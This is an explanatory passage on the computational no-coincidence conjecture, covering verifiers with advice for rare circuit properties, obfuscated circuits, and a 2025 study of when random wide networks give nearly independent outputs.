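The first step treats the outputs as independent and uses the approximation 1 − t ≈ e^−t for small t. For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and about 1,000 of them should give outputs ending in ten zeros. The chance of getting none is e^−1024, or about 10^−445.

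A circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns an ending of zeros into an ending of ones, and V could check this easily. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this kind, which advice can point out. V may wrongly accept some circuits without the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random ones. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists consider false.

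The conjecture is only that an explanation exists. Suppose a plain circuit has property P for an obvious reason, and someone obfuscates it into C. The advice for C could consist of the plain circuit, the reason, and the obfuscator's random choices. V could rerun the obfuscator with those choices, confirm that the result is C, and then check the reason. This advice has polynomial length, so circuits like C are not counterexamples to the conjecture. But a researcher who has only C would have to break the obfuscation to find the advice. The conjecture could therefore be true even if every trained network were obfuscated.

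Very small cases provide some evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that when he and his colleagues generated small random circuits with property P, the structure responsible was immediately obvious. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones have little room for anything complicated. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* takes the same view, but points out that the conjecture would be hard to disprove. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could decide exactly which circuits have the property, and V wouldn't need any advice, so disproving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP.

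In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks by replacing random reversible circuits with networks with random weights. In their version, the rare property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. The estimate of its probability works only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they investigated when this happens.

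The answer depends on the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Under a natural choice of settings, a wide, deep network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over the standard bell curve. Ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its output is never negative, so its average is above zero. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation rises to about 0.32 after one layer (ReLU followed by a set of weights), 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU's output brings the average to zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

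Random networks of this kind give theorists a test case that more closely resembles the systems they care about. But Dunbar and Aaronson's result doesn't cover training, and for most functions it requires the network's width to grow exponentially with its depth.

If the conjecture is false, every candidate for V that rejects enough random circuits must miss some circuits that have the property. Those circuits could still be very rare, and gradient descent might never reach them. The conjecture's failure therefore wouldn't justify Dunbar and Aaronson's claim that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.
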